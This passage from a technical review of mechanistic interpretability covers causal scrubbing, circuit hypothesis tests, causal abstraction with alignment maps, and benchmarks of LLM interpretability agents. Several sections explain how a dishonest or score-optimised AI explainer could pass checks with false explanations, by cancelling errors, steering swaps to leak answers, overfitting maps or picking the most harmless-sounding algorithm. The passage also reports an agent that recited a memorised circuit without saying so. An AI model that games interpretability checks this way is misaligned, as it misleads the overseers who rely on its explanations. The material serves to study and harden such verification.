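| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Queries also use heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account was plausible, and each part of it did moderately well alone, but the parts together recovered only about a third of the difference. The account describes a mechanism that can complete repeated sequences, but the induction heads in this model also used other information. For example, they seem to respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage, which a rule about one preceding token can't capture.

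The exceptions in the last row cover the previous-token head's unusual behavior around some quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and on "to" and full stops. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped this head's attention pattern only between positions in the same group.

The researchers could have reached a high score with less work by not scrubbing the previous-token head or the heads that attend to copies. That version recovered 91 per cent, more than any hypothesis in the table, but they kept looking because it explained less about how those heads behave.

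### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". The program uses the interpretation only to sort inputs into groups, then checks whether inputs in the same group are interchangeable. It never compares a node's activation with the value in the interpretation. If the explainer relabelled A as "the first number is 3 or less" and changed D's rule to match, the groups and the score would stay the same. That relabelling is harmless, but the test also can't distinguish between a head that represents a property in a simple way and one that represents it in an obscure way.

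A hypothesis can pass just by being vague. For example, the single-node interpretation "the model's answer depends on whether the string is balanced" allows swaps only between final answers with the same correct label. These swaps leave the parenthesis model's loss unchanged, so the interpretation scores 100 per cent without explaining anything about the mechanism. Chan and colleagues use it as a reference point. They prefer more specific hypotheses when scores are similar, but being specific does not itself raise the score.

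More serious failures happen when two errors cancel out. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score that the model gives the right word, a second head subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3:

10 − 3 + 3 = 10

The explainer claims that only the induction head matters, so the program resamples everything else. If those other parts contribute nothing on average on random inputs, the word's score stays at 10 and the hypothesis passes, even though it omits two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues think such an exact match would seldom happen by accident, but it might happen if somebody kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the numbers matched, as a search program or an AI explainer trained to raise the score would.

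Scrubbing can even make a model perform better than it really does. In another of their examples, a model has to guess the last binary digit of a number's hash, which is a scrambled version of the number. The model can't compute the hash. Half the questions are easy, with 2 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The other half are hard, with 10 points for a right answer and −20 for a wrong one. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model's best policy is to guess on easy questions and say "I don't know" on hard ones.

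A false hypothesis holds that the model gives its guess on easy questions and the *correct answer* on hard ones. Suppose the correct answer to a hard question is 1. The program replaces the question with a random one that also yields 1 under the hypothesis. Half of these are hard questions, and the model says "I don't know". The other half are easy questions on which the model happens to guess 1, which the program then marks as a correct answer to the hard question. The average points are:

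| | Untouched model | Scrubbed model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard questions | 0 | 5 |
| All questions | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The explainer has covertly fed the model the correct answers through the choice of swaps. A result ten times too high would look suspicious, but a dishonest explainer needs to inflate the result only enough to offset the hypothesis's errors elsewhere.

A milder version of the problem appeared in the real experiments. The hypothesis about separate checks at each position recovered 77 per cent of the loss. When the researchers split each position's signal into four parts and took each part from a separately drawn input, the score rose to 84 per cent, even though the hypothesis was now more specific and should have been harder to satisfy. Averaging can explain this kind of improvement. If a noise term *e* has variance σ², and the program draws the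 two halves of *e* from different inputs, the variance of *e*₁/2 + *e*₂/2 is σ²/2. In the parenthesis model, averaging sometimes diluted misleading evidence in one part of the signal in the same way. Chan and colleagues concluded that the higher score was not legitimate.

### A rival who adds what is missing

All of these failures arise because the hypothesis leaves out some relationship between parts of the model. Chan and colleagues therefore propose letting a rival add a second hypothesis. The program then makes a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. If the predicted performance changes considerably, the first hypothesis left out something important.

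In the cancellation example, the rival adds the head that subtracts 3. The predicted score falls from 10 to 7, which no longer matches the model, so the explainer has to find the missing 3. In the guessing game, the rival points out that the difficulty of the question matters, so the program can replace hard questions only with other hard questions, and the average falls from 2.625 back to the model's true 0.25. In the parenthesis experiment, the rival would insist on drawing the four parts together, returning the score to 77 per cent.

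The researchers had hoped for something like a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. They now suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation of a neural network. Influenced by the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments, they regard an explanation as an argument that later evidence may overturn. The rival is meant to make the conclusions reliable even if the person or system searching for hypotheses is acting in bad faith.

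The researchers couldn't close one gap in the proposal. The explainer and the rival may each redraw the model's graph, which can leave two graphs that no single experiment can combine. The Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. The researchers also had no settled way to reward specific hypotheses or to keep the combined ones understandable. Even with a working procedure, a false hypothesis would survive if the rival was too weak to find the omission or chose not to expose it.

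### Statistical tests of published circuits

Many published explanations claim less than a causal scrubbing hypothesis does. They name a circuit and what it is for, without assigning a property to each node. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), devised three strict tests for such claims:

- *Equivalence.* On a random example of the task, the circuit alone should be as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. The test allows a deviation of up to 10 percentage points from one half. It counts only how often each does better and ignores by how much, so large errors in both directions could balance out.
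- *Independence.* After the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the performance of the full model.
- *Minimality.* Every connection in the circuit should matter. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much its performance changes when they remove a connection from one of them. A connection is unnecessary if the data show that removing it has a larger effect in no more than 90 per cent of these comparisons.

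They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers built by compiling short programs, so the right circuit was known. Both fitted the criteria well. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. Two circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next two digits should be greater than 73.

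Although the two GPT-2 circuits failed strict tests, they reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections from the Mary-and-John circuit and about 50 per cent from the year circuit with little effect on how closely they matched the model. The Mary-and-John circuit also contains heads that work against the right answer, so its match with the model sometimes got worse and then better as the researchers removed more connections. Because of heads like these, the cancelling errors described above can occur in a real network.

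Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the data don't reveal a problem, which is more likely with less data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass.

Their results also depended on what replaced the missing activations. In the main experiments, the researchers took replacements from a near-copy of the text, such as one with 1901 in place of 1973. Removing the entire model then did less damage than removing only the Mary-and-John circuit or the year circuit. When they used zeros instead, this pattern disappeared. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, and added that circuits in general are not robust to changes in the experimental set-up.

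The year sentence shows why the choice matters. One component might signal "the next token is a year" and another "greater than 73".

| Replacement for both activations | Is "next token is a year" lost? | Is "greater than 73" lost? |
|---|---|---|
| From the near-copy with 1901 | No | Yes |
| From a random text | Usually | Yes |
| Zero | Yes | Yes, and later layers may receive a value they never met in training |

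A circuit that omits the first component would look complete with replacements from the near-copy but incomplete with replacements from random texts. Both results would be correct, because the near-copy tests how the model chooses among years, while random texts test how it comes to write a year at all. The verifier should therefore choose the replacement in advance.

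## Causal abstraction, and how a wrong algorithm can pass an intervention test

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave a model's performance unchanged, while a related approach makes swaps that should change the model's answer in a predicted way, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons. The explainer writes a small algorithm and specifies which activations store each of its variables. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed this definition in 2019 for causal models in general. Atticus Geiger and colleagues propose it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

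### One swap in an addition task

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the explainer proposes this algorithm:

*S* = *a* + *b*

output = *S* + *c*

The experimenter picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, *S* is 1 + 2 = 3 on the base and 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, so running the base with *S* from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, the experimenter runs it on the base input, replaces the activations that supposedly store *S* with those from the source run, and checks whether the output is 12. This form of activation patching is called an *interchange intervention*. If the algorithm instead computed *T* = *b* + *c* first, swapping in *T* from the source would give 1 + 12 = 13.

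The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. If a task has two possible answers and the swap should change the answer in half the pairs, a swap with no effect on the network's output scores 50 per cent.

Often no single neuron stores the variable. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *n*₁ = *S* + 2*c* and *n*₂ = 2*S* − *c*, and the later layers compute (3*n*₁ + *n*₂)/5, which equals *S* + *c*. Copying either neuron from the source gives the wrong answer:

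| Run | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| Base with *n*₁ from the source | 23 | 3 | 14.4 |
| Base with *n*₂ from the source | 9 | 11 | 7.6 |
| Base with *S* from the source | 15 | 15 | 12 |

To swap *S* alone, the experimenter needs an *alignment map*. This is a reversible function φ that turns the activations into a list of numbers in which each variable has its own entry. Here φ computes *S* = (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/5 and *c* = (2*n*₁ − *n*₂)/5. The experimenter applies φ to both runs, combines *S* = 9 from the source with *c* = 3 from the base, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get the activations 15 and 15.

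Researchers usually find the map φ by training it. In *distributed alignment search*, they keep the network fixed and adjust φ until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs on training pairs, then measure accuracy on new pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the standard version, in which φ is an orthogonal matrix that can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them. Whether or not φ is orthogonal, a high score is partly the result of training it to match the algorithm.

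### How the map can do the computation

Suppose the layer in the addition example has three more neurons, which store *a*, *b* and *c* but have no effect on the output. An explainer now makes the false claim that the network starts by multiplying:

*P* = *a* × *b*

output = *P*/*b* + *b* + *c*

This algorithm gives the right sum whenever *b* isn't zero. With *P* = 20 from the source, it predicts 20/2 + 2 + 3 = 15. A flexible enough map can make the network output 15 too. The map reads the three numbers from the activations and represents *P* separately. When the experimenter inserts 20, the inverse map calculates the answer, 15, and returns activations that lead to it, such as *n*₁ = 20 and *n*₂ = 15. The algorithm can pass every swap this way, although the map does all the multiplication and division.

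Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how general the problem is. If φ may be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, for swaps between real inputs and under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and for digital images of a fixed size.
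- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give every variable a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep different inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored. Some language models can't produce certain tokens whatever their activations, which would break the third assumption, but the researchers consider this rare in practice.

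For a single layer, the proof works as follows:

1. For every real input, φ turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers, and each number in the list is enough to identify the input. This is possible because there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers.
2. The experimenter replaces one number with its value on the source. That number now identifies the source and the rest identify the base, so the list contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's output after the swap.
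3. If the base and source differ, this mixed list never occurs on a real input, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. The proof sends it to activations that no real input produces and that make the network give the algorithm's output.
4. Each output has uncountably many such activations, so φ⁻¹ can send every mixed list to a different one, and φ stays reversible.

If the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the output is right because the network solves the task.

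The map in this proof is essentially a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that training could find such a map, or that a trained map would work on new inputs.

### Untrained language models that pass

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce such maps, using sentences like the earlier Mary-and-John example, which ends just before the recipient's name. Their algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, in both trained and random-parameter versions. For φ, they trained a reversible neural network on a million swaps.

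On sentences that weren't used to train the map, models of every size with random parameters scored 100 per cent, or very close to it. These models can't do the task at all, and the two smallest can't do it even after training. For the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps instead rose with the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

The test sentences were new, but they used names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they couldn't find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent, and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success on the random model may therefore have depended on reusing names from training.

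A second experiment used small networks with a known mechanism. The task was to check three conditions, A, B and C, and answer "true" if both A and B hold or both B and C hold. An equivalent rule is that B holds and so does at least one of A and C. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to compute the answer by the first rule and some by the second, then tested both algorithms on each kind. The table gives approximate accuracies at the layer where they had trained the network to store the variables:

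| Rule built into the network | Rule in the explanation | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 65% | 100% |

With the linear map, the test separated the right explanation from the wrong one, but with the non-linear map, both passed. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the result for untrained language models. A verifier could reject an untrained model just by observing that it can't do the task, but these networks answered more than 99.9 per cent of questions correctly.

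Flexible maps don't always succeed, however. The researchers also tested the claim that another network, which compared two pairs of vectors, first copies one of the vectors. Even a non-linear map could not fit the 1,280,000 training samples, and accuracy stayed around 50 per cent. When the researchers used only 1,000 samples, the map could memorise them and reached over 99 per cent accuracy on those samples.

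### Patches that use an unrelated pathway

A linear map can connect parts of a network that don't normally work together, even though it can't hold an arbitrary lookup table. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied *subspace patching*, which swaps activations only along chosen directions, as in the swap of *S* above. It showed that a patch can change the output as if a feature had changed, when the patch has actually activated a "dormant parallel pathway".

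For example, suppose an activation *x* is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, *y*, is zero on every ordinary input, but a positive value would make the model write "she". The model normally uses other activations to choose the pronoun. An explainer claims that *u* = (*x* + *y*)/2 stores the person's gender, and the map keeps the remaining information from *x* and *y* in *w* = (*x* − *y*)/2.

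| Run | *x* | *y* | *u* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (a man) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Source (a woman) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base with *u* from the source | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, *y* is 1 and the model outputs "she". The patch uses a difference that normally has no effect on the model's output to create a signal that never occurs when the model runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence, not that it is useless. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that these patches aren't necessarily unfaithful, because a correct representation can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. In the addition network, for example, raising *n*₁ by 1 and lowering *n*₂ by 3 doesn't change the output. Swapping *S* changes the two neurons by (6, 12), which is the sum of (9, 3) and (−3, 9), and the second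 part has no effect on the output. Yet the network does store *S* in these two neurons. A verifier therefore can't reject a patch just because part of it lies in directions that later layers ignore.

False features can also arise without a dormant pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe maps that join a direction separating two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions may be active in normal use. They prove that an invertible linear map can do this if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too.

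They first tested this with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the subject's gender control the verb. This false explanation is easy to reject, because the unpatched model doesn't follow the rule.

Their second, more plausible hypothesis was that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers as people do, by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, and that it stores the carry as a variable. The model gets more than 99 per cent of these sums right. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the hypothesis is right, copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't reliably produce this effect, but a slightly more flexible map could. It rotated the activations and then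 applied an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues then moved the model's activations to different points in the plane of those two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, but the direction that changed the answer by ten was at right angles to it. They could also link the carry to changes other than ten. Ablating the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after ablating random planes. This is good evidence that the model barely uses the plane when adding, though models can compensate for a missing component. The model might also store the carry in a non-linear form that this map can't find.

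In the same check on a real rule of English, that "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", the unpatched sentences already lay in the part of the plane that produces the right verb. A verifier could therefore plot where ordinary inputs fall before patching, which would have revealed the problem with the carry.

One could also check whether the patched activations resemble those on ordinary inputs. This would help with dormant pathways, but a parasite feature could still pass because the patch may produce a state that the model normally reaches from other inputs.

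### Several explanations of the same network

Different algorithms can pass even when the map doesn't transform the activations. Suppose three neurons store *a*, *b* and *c*, and the next layer adds all three at once. One explainer claims that the network first computes *a* + *b* and stores the sum in the first two neurons. Another claims that it first computes *b* + *c* and stores the sum in the last two. With the earlier base and source, copying the first two neurons gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Both explanations predict the results of their own swaps perfectly, although they disagree about which addition comes first and the network does both at once.

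*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in trained networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a program to enumerate every candidate explanation. In all cases, more than one explanation met the field's usual criteria. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network under interventions, and one algorithm matched different subspaces of the network. Full enumeration is impossible for a large language model, so the number of alternatives there is unknown.

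How much this matters depends on what the user wants from the explanation. Either addition algorithm is good enough to predict the results of its own swaps. But someone who wants to monitor or remove a variable needs to know where it is, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show this. A misleading explainer could also submit whichever passing algorithm sounds most harmless.

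Passing an intervention test also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. A full copy of the network's computation would match the network under every intervention, but it wouldn't make the network easier to understand.

### Restricting the map

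The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store each variable along straight directions in activation space. A stricter rule would allow only groups of individual neurons, which assumes that every variable has neurons of its own. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that the linear hypothesis doesn't always hold, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a network stores a variable in a form that the map can't express, the test may reject a correct algorithm. Allowing more flexible maps makes the test more complete but less sound. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is represented linearly.

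A verifier could instead allow complex maps but penalise them, on the assumption that networks store the variables they use in a simpler form than those they don't. Results from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model give this assumption some support. An eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, and even before training began, but maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. There is no accepted rule for how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, and researchers have long disagreed about how complex a probe may be. A verifier can at least run the test on an untrained copy of the network, as in the control for feature scores, to see how much a map of a given complexity can achieve without a learned mechanism.

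Fixing the map before the test prevents the explainer from fitting the map to the test pairs. Doing so assumes that the network keeps each variable in the same place for every test input. This step isn't enough on its own, because an explainer that can predict the test inputs could submit a lookup table in advance.

The verifier therefore also needs inputs that the explainer couldn't use to build the map. Testing on them assumes that the network encodes new cases the same way, and a correct explanation may fail if it doesn't. The new inputs must also differ from the old ones in ways that could expose a false explanation. New sentences with familiar names didn't expose the false explanation of the untrained language model, but new names did. In the task with conditions A, B and C, the wrong algorithm still passed when tested on new random samples of the same kind as the training pairs.

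## Circuit-explaining agents graded against published human findings

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction test a hypothesis that somebody has already written, usually after a long series of experiments. Language-model agents can now run such experiments and write the hypothesis themselves. One way to grade these agents, called replication, is to give them a circuit that people have already explained and check whether they reach the published explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that did fairly well on such a test and showed why its success is weak evidence that its explanations are right.

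### An agent on six published circuits

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives a list of the circuit's components and 20 example prompts, so it only has to work out what each attention head or MLP does. It studies one component at a time. It can look at where a head attends, patch in activations from another prompt, and use the *logit lens*, which estimates the words that a component's output promotes, much as VocabProj does for a feature. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, often using prompts it wrote itself. For example, when studying one head in the Mary-and-John circuit, it replaced the people with a company and a client to see whether the head responds only to human names. Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups them by function.

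| Task | Subject model | Components | Published groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

Haklay and colleagues used three metrics:

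- *Component functionality accuracy.* GPT-5, the judge, matches the agent's description of each component to one of the published descriptions. The score is the share of components matched to the right group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy.* The judge does the same with the description of each of the agent's groups. If it matches a group of five heads to the published "name movers", and four of the five are published name movers, that group scores 0.8. The final score is the average over groups.
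- *Component assignment accuracy.* This ignores the descriptions. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whichever way gives the most overlap, then counts the share of components that fall in matching groups.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component analysis. For comparison, the researchers built a *one-shot* system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives the results of a fixed set of experiments and writes its description in a single pass. The two systems performed about equally well. Both came reasonably close to the human accounts, but neither matched them consistently.

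This could mean that choosing experiments adds little, or that the metrics can't detect what it adds. For example, the agent described one name-moving head as working for people but not for companies, a distinction it drew from its own prompts. The judge only has to match the description to a published group, so this detail doesn't affect the score, whether it is right or wrong.

A system can also score points on these metrics while understanding little about the circuit. If its every description matched the largest published group, it would get the score in the table's last column on the first metric, which is 63 per cent for the boxes task. In the year circuit, one published group has eight attention heads and the other has four MLPs, so sorting the components by type would reproduce both groups perfectly.

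### Errors in the answer key

Two of the answer keys describe the GPT-2 circuits that failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. Those tests concerned which components belong to the circuit, but the published descriptions of individual components can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. The label captures part of what the head does, but an agent that described the rest could lose marks even though its answer was more accurate than the key.

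The boxes task has the same problem on a larger scale. Its prompts list objects in labelled boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains". According to the published account, 40 heads are "value fetchers" that attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so only 2 per cent of the time. For some heads, the logit lens gave an incorrect object as the top word in more than 60 per cent of examples. A patching test was less damaging to the published account. Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt noticeably raised the probability of the correct object in only 3 to 18 per cent of examples, so the heads did not often work against the correct answer. However, a head with no effect would also do well on this test.

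### Memory and guessing

The Mary-and-John circuit is one of the best-known results in the field, and it was probably in Claude's training data. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the circuit without running any experiments, the answer they printed listed 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number with their published roles, plus one head that isn't in the published circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced several of the heads from memory, though less accurately. The agent's summary of one head begins with the head's layer and number. A judge that had memorized the circuit might match such a summary to the published finding without considering the description, unless someone removed the number first.

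Memorisation was hard to detect from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. Its answers weren't perfect either, although it could recite most of the circuit when asked. Imperfect answers that don't use the published terms therefore don't show that an agent worked them out itself.

Claude didn't recognise the boxes circuit, but it could guess much of the published account from a single example prompt. It proposed that early heads link each object to its box, later heads store the link, and the last heads look up the box in the question and copy its contents. Anyone designing a system for this task might suggest something similar. Published circuits mostly concern simple tasks with few plausible mechanisms, so a good guess can match the published findings even if the explainer has learned nothing about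 the network.

To find out how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers corrupted the experimental results for the Mary-and-John task. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

A system that relied only on memory should score the same at every α. Both systems' scores changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell clearly above that, so memory alone can't explain their performance. The scores may have stayed stable at lower noise levels because memory filled in what the noise hid, or because the systems recovered the original pattern from the noisy results.

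A calculation shows why recovery is plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to some other word. At α = 0.7, the right name keeps about 0.27 and the other word gets about 0.63, so the wrong word looks more important in a single prompt. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the 0.63 lands on a different word every time, while the 0.27 stays on the right name. A careful reader could find the pattern by comparing ten prompts. It would be even easier to find with the logit lens, because the shuffled peak usually lands on a random token from the model's vocabulary, which looks out of place beside a name. At α = 0.9, the right name keeps only about 0.09, which is much easier to miss.

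The drop at high noise also doesn't rule out that memory helped when the results were clean. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed corrupted evidence even when it remembered the right answer. With clean results, it could still have used memory to choose which hypothesis to test first.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that control where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that control what it writes (OV), and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

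dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the probabilities before and after the swap are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers averaged this distance over 40 examples for every pair of heads in a circuit, then used the distances to score each way of grouping the heads. The *silhouette score* of a head is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

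where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its own group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | One-shot system |
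|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Mary and John (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The year circuit is missing because the test covers only attention heads, and all of that circuit's heads belong to one group.

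Expert groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the published groupings reflect how the heads work. The agent's groups also beat random ones on average. But even the expert scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, and close to zero for the colours task. Random groups score below zero partly because the formula compares a head's own group with the nearest other group, and when there are several others, one is more likely to be closer by chance. The agent's best runs beat the experts on three tasks, but each was the best of up to fifteen runs, and the acronym circuit has only eight heads.

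In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree more with the published groups. The rank correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.74 in those four and was 0.03 for the Pythia circuit. A researcher could therefore use the swap score to choose among several runs of an agent on a circuit that nobody has explained.

However, the swap score depends only on which heads are grouped together. An explainer could call the name movers "heads that detect punctuation" and get the same score. The test can catch a false claim that two heads do the same job, if the swap disturbs the output, but it can't catch a false claim about what the job is. It can also misjudge whether heads belong together. Swapping the weights of two heads that both have little effect on the output changes little, so they will look similar whatever they do. And two heads that do the same job in different layers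 may look different, because each head's weights are adapted to the activations at its own layer. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves all the problems with replication.

### A second study, with known roles

A few months later, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided published circuits for most of their tests. They used 84 small transformers whose mechanisms researchers had built in from short programs, so the role of each of the 163 components was known. They left out two models of the Mary-and-John task in case the agents remembered the answer.

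The HyVE agent first observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, plans a causal experiment and predicts its result. It then writes and runs the code, and decides for itself whether the outcome supports or refutes the hypothesis. It is instructed to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation, it proposes another hypothesis, up to a total of three per component. Finally, it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role, and describes the task that the whole circuit performs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counts.

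| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| The same, without the validation stage | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", which transform the value at each position, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators", which summarise several positions. Calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would therefore be right 64 per cent of the time, without examining any of the models. The role descriptions are harder to guess, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 on them.

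Agents could also partly guess the task, because they received examples of its inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same underlying model on 31 of the tasks. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the subject model. Yet both systems described about 77 per cent of the tasks correctly, so the task score alone couldn't show whether an agent had tested its explanation or had never loaded the model. HyVE did better on the individual components.

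Removing the validation stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points. For 17 components, human raters also scored how well the planned experiments tested the hypotheses, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, at 1.71, while Claude's scored 1.24. However, nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, while Claude's nearly always ran. The raters agreed only moderately on the plan scores, so small differences between models mean little.

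The researchers then tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using ten components related to adding three numbers. They worked out the reference roles themselves with ablation and patching, and kept some components that seem to contain the answer but have little effect on it. Removing the last MLP, for example, lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent, although the logit lens shows a strong signal for the answer there. Three people rated the descriptions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small models, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it took signals like the one in the last MLP as evidence of a causal role. Gemini's good record on small models with known answers didn't carry over to Llama-3-8B, although ten components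 are a small sample.

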